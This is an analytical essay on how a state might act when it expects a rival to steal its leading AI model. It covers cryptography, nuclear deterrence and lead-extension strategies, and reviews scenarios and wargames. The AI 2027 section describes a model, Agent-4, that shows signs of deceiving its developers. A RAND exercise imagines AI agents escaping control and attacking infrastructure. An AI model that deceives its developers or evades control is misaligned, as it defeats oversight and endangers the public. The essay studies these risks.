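The advantage lasts longer for messages that the owner has already recorded. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. If China stole a working method in late 2027, a company that had already switched to stronger encryption would have protected only the messages it sent after switching. Each month a company delays switching adds another month of messages that China might one day read.

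The US government seems to have responded by speeding up the defence and slowing the research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the government had been discussing the problem privately with AI companies since the summer. It asked them to pause this line of work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them paused. On 2 December the NSA publicly called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

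Because the warning was public, China also learned that it should switch, so the United States gave up some of its chance to read Chinese messages. Fear of theft did create urgency, but at least in public, the urgency seems to have been about defence rather than exploiting an advantage before it disappeared.

Much of the evidence that would test this interpretation is not public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards, or said whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, there may have been little to exploit yet, and restraint may have meant giving up little. The NSA breaks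 codes as well as protecting them, and it had months to use the findings secretly, but no public evidence shows whether it did.

American banks and companies rely on the same kinds of encryption as everyone else, so the government also had an unusually strong reason to put defence first. It might behave differently if M found a flaw in equipment that only the Chinese armed forces use.

An earlier case shows how much faster an AI can find a weakness than people can remove one. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital documents. The work took Claude about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic published the attack because no working system used HAWK. Replacing an algorithm already in use takes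 months, even for companies that treat the job as urgent.

Hurrying the switch is also risky, because researchers have had less time to look for attacks on the new algorithms. In the same week as the NSA's warning, Anthropic reported that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon the affected standard it had chosen. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms and could still drop weak candidates. He made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems such algorithms depend on.

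### Repairs that outlast the lead

Of the ways the leader could use M, finding and fixing flaws in its own software keeps the most value once B reaches parity. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in Firefox as in an average month of 2025, with help from Mythos Preview. This work is more urgent if the leader expects M to be stolen, because B would use its copy to look for the same flaws.

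In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter describing a "limited window" for strengthening defences against AI-assisted hacking. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories thought organisations had only months to prepare. The letter called this period "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). This is a clear example of use-it-or-lose-it pressure that doesn't involve launching an attack.

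M can't finish the job alone, because every hospital and water company has to install the repairs, and a faulty repair could stop equipment that patients depend on. If A has six months but its hospitals need eight to test and install everything, A has to leave some flaws open or accept some untested repairs. Better defences would also make A less afraid of retaliation by hackers, so they might not entirely reassure B.

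### Force against a nuclear-armed rival

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI won't let one nuclear power conquer another, partly because fielding new weapons takes time. M might design an excellent swarm of drones, but A would still have to build factories, produce the drones and teach its forces to use them. Each step involves many small decisions by people who disagree. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, who report it in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026). He compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". On this view, A would have little more than good designs after six months of sole access to M.

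Anthropic disagrees and expects states to field new AI abilities in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years". Both views could be right, because A can quickly update the software on drones it already owns but can't quickly build a new fleet.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani considered how AI might help a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, and found that the attacker would need near-perfect results. Suppose B has ten missile submarines at sea and M gives A a 99% chance of sinking each one. If these chances are independent, there is still a 10% chance that at least one survives, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. B could also protect its mobile launchers by using netting and decoys and driving them faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Building a missile defence that could stop the surviving missiles would take A years.

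They are also sceptical about threats. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output but have had little success changing its behaviour on matters it cares about. A short lead in AI would probably give A even less influence over a much stronger nuclear power.

But Winter-Levy accepts that there could be dangerous periods if AI progress turned into military advantage faster than rivals could adapt. Such an advantage could come from software that analyses satellite images and intercepted signals A already collects. This would need no visible construction, so B might not know that A had suddenly become able to find B's launchers.

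Pruet and colleagues give an example of how large such a gap could become. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040, long before the submarines the United States is now building retire. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary research. A would still have to put new sensors in the ocean, which would give B some warning.

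*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead is dangerous because it makes a disarming strike possible. Such a strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours, so a six-month window would be long enough if A had everything ready. The disagreement with the sceptics is therefore mostly about how long the preparation would take and whether any leader would trust an attack that nobody could test.

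Some leaders might settle for less than certainty. Many academics think a nuclear attack makes no sense if even a tenth of the enemy's weapons survive, but American policy has long aimed to limit the damage in a nuclear war, on the view that losing 2 cities is very different from losing 20. A government that holds this view would find a partial advantage from M more valuable, but it would not necessarily want to start a war.

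A leader might be more tempted by a smaller prize, such as disputed territory. Fearon notes that early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, which it had long disputed with Armenia. The loser doesn't get such territory back merely by buying drones later. A leader that wants a particular piece of land therefore has more reason to rush than one content with existing borders. Fearon gives the example of China using AGI to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, though China would have to be the leader to do this.

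### Turning a short lead into a longer one

If M doubles the speed of A's research, A can do a year's work in six months of sole access. A will then still have a better model when B gets M. Speeding up research is the only use in the table that directly renews the lead, although B may steal the new model too.

It also means that A loses more progress when it stops research to run tests. If research is running at double speed, a three-month test loses what would ordinarily be six months of progress. At ten times the ordinary speed, it loses 30 months. Yet skipping the test could be especially harmful here, because M may pass a hidden flaw on to the models it helps to build.

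Anthropic's essay argues for using a short lead to get a longer one. According to the essay, Chinese companies have talented researchers but too few chips, and keep up by smuggling American chips, using chips in foreign data centres and distilling American models. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By another estimate, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls.

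Anthropic expects this advantage to compound, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and AI is doing more of the research. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, a breakthrough that American companies released in 2028 would have no Chinese equivalent until 2029 or 2030. Democracies could use that time to set rules for AI. Companies would also feel less pressure to release models without proper tests. Brundage warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners.

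This plan proposes closing the gaps in chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI, but none of these would stop a spy from copying weights. In the example with invented dates, theft and set-up take six months, so a 24-month lead would still shrink to six. Chip controls would limit how widely China could use a stolen model, but China might need only a few copies for hacking.

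A longer lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it for testing. Anthropic's argument that advantages compound gives companies a reason to keep advancing their AI instead. A Chinese government that expected the plan to succeed would think it was running out of time to act, much as Japan did when it lost its oil supply in 1941.

The plan is also slow compared with a lead of a few months. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-May. A government could start to extend its lead within six months, but would have to keep up the effort for years.

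Anthropic also wants American companies to win foreign customers now, before Chinese alternatives become established. How long they keep those customers depends on how easily the customers can switch. If A loses 3% of its remaining new customers each month once B sells an equally good model, 69% are left after a year. At 10% a month, 28% are left. Technical standards may last longer because other companies build products around them, but agreeing on standards usually takes years.

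A company in a hurry to sell a model can still hold back some of its abilities at first. In September 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model widely but at first give only trusted testers access to its most powerful hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reassure both governments and investors. A company can stage a release this way only if it can reliably separate the dangerous abilities from the ones it sells.

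### Bargaining while ahead

A could instead offer B access to M, or help with using it, in return for limits on dangerous AI. As with selling a licence, A would get less as the theft drew nearer, so it would have a reason to start talks early. But negotiating an agreement that includes data centre inspections could easily take longer than six months. If the two sides rushed the inspection rules, either might cheat without the other noticing.

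Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. But the American nuclear monopoly made Stalin less willing to compromise, so a leader can't count on its lead to help. A deal that B accepts only because it is behind may also collapse once B catches up. Mazarr proposes that the two sides promise not to attack each other's AI development. That promise could still suit both sides once they are level, so A would have less need to secure it before July.

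### The Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller propose an alternative, AGI Rideout, that doesn't depend on exploiting a lead. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces as those forces change. They intend the strategy to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave the government with as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow AI down.

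Such preparations would make July less frightening for a leader that expects theft. If A's networks, data centres and armed forces can cope with a rival that has M, A loses less at parity and has less reason to gamble beforehand. Switching to post-quantum cryptography is a similar measure, because it protects future messages whether China steals the companies' methods or discovers them itself.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes an economic argument for the same approach. It compares AI competition to a marathon in which a country's score is its gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. If rushing M into use earns A an extra 10 points but adds a 20% chance of an accident that loses it 60, the expected loss is 12 points, so A does better to take its time even if B then catches up.

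Riding out parity takes preparation, and A would have little time to prepare if it started only after finishing M. The strategy also works only if A's defences can keep up with B's new abilities. If AI research became so fast that a few months' lead might let one state disable the other's weapons, A might not trust its defences enough to wait, and B might not believe that A was waiting.

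## Exercises and scenarios in which the lead is stolen

No government is known to have lost its best AI model to a rival, so nobody has seen how one would react. Researchers have tried to find out by writing detailed scenarios and by running exercises in which people play the officials who would have to respond. These methods can reveal choices and pressures that a formal model leaves out, but they are much worse at showing how likely each choice is.

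### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known story of a stolen lead is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of how superhuman AI might arrive. In it, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they acknowledge that much of it is guesswork.

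In the story's mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain, close to the gap testers found for real Chinese models that summer. Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. So China's leaders must decide whether to take the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one that may be harder to steal.

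In the story, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, and Agent-2 later makes it three times as fast. Agent-2's gain is four times as large (200% rather than 50%), so, ignoring the months lost, China should wait for Agent-2 unless it thinks waiting would reduce its chance of success by more than three-quarters. A thief with only one good attempt may leave several models alone and then take an important one almost as soon as it exists, so a leader can't infer that its next model is safe because none has been stolen before.

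| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | OpenBrain is still training Agent-2 and decides not to release it |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2, and the United States tries to sabotage DeepCent |
| August 2027 | DeepCent is two months behind, and the White House asks for a plan to attack Chinese data centres |
| October 2027 | A committee of officials and company leaders votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which may be working against its developers |
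| November 2027 | China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the president refuses |

An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the theft as it happens. The White House sends military and intelligence staff to join the company's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do little damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing to one heavily protected site with no outside connections. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, but there is no war.

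In AI 2027, American officials see Agent-2's hacking ability as a critical military advantage, but they don't rush to use it before China gets a copy. China steals the model within weeks, and the United States attacks only in retaliation. The rush comes later, in research. When Agent-4 shows signs of deceiving its developers, the safety team wants to stop using it, but the committee fears losing the lead because DeepCent is only two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an alternative ending in which the United States slows down.

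As in the earlier lockdown scenario, China's copy of Agent-2 keeps DeepCent close to the lead, while tighter security makes Agent-3 and Agent-4 worth racing for. The risk of theft doesn't make OpenBrain race less beforehand either. Its executives know that a stolen Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research, but they mostly block security measures that would slow their own work.

### Which steps have arguments behind them

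The theft is one of the better-supported steps in the story. AI Futures Project's *Security Forecast*, which accompanies the story, adapts RAND's five security levels. It rates the protection of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, and estimates how fast a thief could move data out. The separate ratings explain why OpenBrain can protect its weights after February while a spy continues to pass its research ideas to Beijing.

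OpenBrain's main defence after the theft is to close most of its fast outside connections. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and copying it over the remaining connections would take more than three months, which implies a limit of about 1.3 megabytes a second. The defence depends heavily on the size of the file, because a thief who could compress the model to a tenth of its size would need only about nine days.

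The decision to have China steal only one model was much less certain, and one of the story's authors later said it could have gone either way. They chose a single theft partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make a second one harder and slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind, so it had less to gain from trying again. In a later online discussion, one participant thought China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 too, because smaller models and better compression had made limits on outgoing data less reassuring.

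A second theft could change the ending in either direction. It would bring DeepCent closer and make the committee more afraid to pause. But if the committee expected China to steal every new model, continuing would no longer preserve much of a lead, which would weaken the case for keeping a suspect model running.

The political steps are mostly assumptions. A different president might have accepted the theft quietly or reacted more violently, and American sabotage might have worked. The author who explained the single theft also thought the story should have explored sabotage between the two projects more fully. The 6–4 vote is meant to show that the decision was close, not to estimate how real officials would vote.

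The committee's fear may also be exaggerated, even on the story's own figures. In August DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace. If that were still true in October, DeepCent would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in the last two, or somewhat less as its AI improved. OpenBrain might then be able to pause for two or three months and still be ahead. A committee that assumes a two-month lead allows at most a two-month pause would hurry more than it needs to.

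In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2, this time when it is more than six months behind. OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors in AI research, so the theft does little to shorten the time that OpenBrain has such a model to itself, but it takes away several months of the American government's lead over China. The theft might put the government under the kind of pressure that OpenBrain already felt from those competitors.

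### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Each of RAND's Day After AGI exercises lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 people, who in most cases play senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The participants hear about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staff, and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis then changes, and usually gets worse, and they discuss it again.

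The exercise closest to a race between A and B is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help.

Participants disagreed about how valuable it would be to develop AGI first. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants most worried about AI safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

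This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring decisive advantages. But Predd and colleagues observed beliefs participants already held. Someone who generally favours a tough policy towards China may be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend aggressive action. If so, changing the belief might not change the advice.

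It is also unclear how these participants would have reacted to an expected theft. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. If they had learned that China would copy the American model in four months, some might have decided that the lead was worth little risk, and others that the usual procedures were far too slow. China's programme in the exercise relies on its own spending, so the participants never faced this question.

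Another exercise, Robot Insurgency, shows how fear of what comes next can affect advice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of it. In the scenario, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control.

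Before they knew who the culprit was, participants agreed that the right response depended on it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted China's help to contain it, which was hardly compatible with a forceful response against China. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even disruptive measures such as shutting down vulnerable systems at home.

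A leader that discovers a theft could be similarly unsure who has M and what the thief will do with it. However, reactions to a deadly attack are a poor guide to reactions to the silent copying of M.

### Other exercises

No published exercise seems to have varied either the chance of theft or the length of the leader's lead while keeping everything else the same. Several use the Day After format for different dangers. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by a virus designed with AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France about criminals exploiting a government-backed model.

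Theft is common in strategy games where teams representing governments and technology companies race to build advanced AI. In one such game, designers who reviewed many sessions found that players used cyberattacks widely, especially for spying, that they had great difficulty cooperating, and that the race tended to produce several winners instead of one. This suggests that people who play a leader soon learn to expect spies, but it doesn't show whether the spying made them more or less hurried.

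### What the exercises can't show

The goal of RAND's exercises is preparedness, according to Girven, who works on the series. The researchers look through their notes for questions officials would need to answer and for plans or abilities the government lacks. Ten people discussing a problem for two hours can find a gap that nobody had noticed. RAND didn't design the exercises to predict decisions, and six such discussions provide very little evidence of how often a real government would choose to attack.

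The mix of players also varies. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants across the four Robot Insurgency runs: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts. In the third run, 9 of the 12 players were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government. The researchers also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. If the fourth group had been more cautious than the third, nobody could tell whether experience or the changed scenario was responsible.

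None of these players could lose a city or an election, so they might recommend a strike that they would never order in a real crisis, or be more patient than a frightened president would be. The two-hour limit could also make every crisis seem more urgent.

A small change in a scenario's script can affect the outcome more than the military situation does. War on the Rocks describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The two states avoided war, although earlier research with AI models as players had led the designers to expect escalation. They avoided it again after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. The designers then gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and this led to war.

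An exercise about theft could easily have the same problem. If the briefing told A's players to "preserve American leadership", they would see a short theft lag as a threat to their mission. If it told them to keep the country safe, they might see less reason to hurry. *AI 2027* isn't an independent check, because it also drew on wargames, according to the summary Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

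### An exercise that would test theft directly

A better test would give every group the same briefing except for the estimated date by which B will copy M's weights. In all versions, B would need two months to get a stolen copy running and 24 months to match M through its own research.

| Version | Expected theft lag | Expected parity |
|---|---|---|
| Early theft | 1 month | 3 months after A finishes M |
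| Late theft | 10 months | 12 months after A finishes M |
| No theft | None expected | 24 months after A finishes M |

The first half would take place before M exists. Players would decide how much to spend on the race and how many safety tests to give up. In the second half, A would have M, and players would decide what to do with it and when. Every group should start the second half from the same position, whatever it chose earlier. Otherwise, the groups that raced harder would face a different problem from the rest.

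If the calming argument is right, groups that expect an early theft will spend less and keep more of their tests in the first half. If the opposing argument is right, they will act sooner in the second half, with fewer tests or more force. If players foresaw the second half and spent heavily to avoid being the victim, that would support the model in which a hurried winner makes the race as intense as before.

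Designers should give players some options that take weeks and others that take a year, including repairs that remain useful after parity. If an attack takes five months to prepare, groups that expect parity in three months can't finish one, and the early-theft version will look peaceful simply because they lacked time. Designers should also place the theft estimate among several others so that players don't guess what the exercise is about. An organiser should play B from a fixed script at first, because differences in B's boldness between rooms could hide the effect of the theft lag.

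The exercise would need many more decisions than RAND's exercises have produced. Suppose 20% of players would recommend sabotage or an attack if they expected no theft, and 40% would if they expected an early theft. Researchers would need about 80 independent decisions in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each group of ten players counts as one decision, the comparison would take 1,600 players.

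Having players vote privately before any discussion would reduce the number needed to about 160, not many more than the 119 who took part in the pandemic exercises. The groups could then talk and vote again, which would show, less precisely, whether discussion makes people more or less hasty. Players should also record beforehand how large and lasting they think a first-mover advantage would be. If an early theft hurried only the players who expected a large, lasting advantage, Predd and colleagues' finding would seem less likely to reflect a difference in temperament and more likely to reflect a cause of use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

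Players would still have nothing real to lose, so they might be too bold. This matters less for comparing versions of the exercise than for predicting what leaders would do, because players who are too bold should be too bold in every version. It would still matter if real danger changed how people respond to deadlines. For example, a president facing nuclear retaliation might let a chance to act expire when a player would take it.
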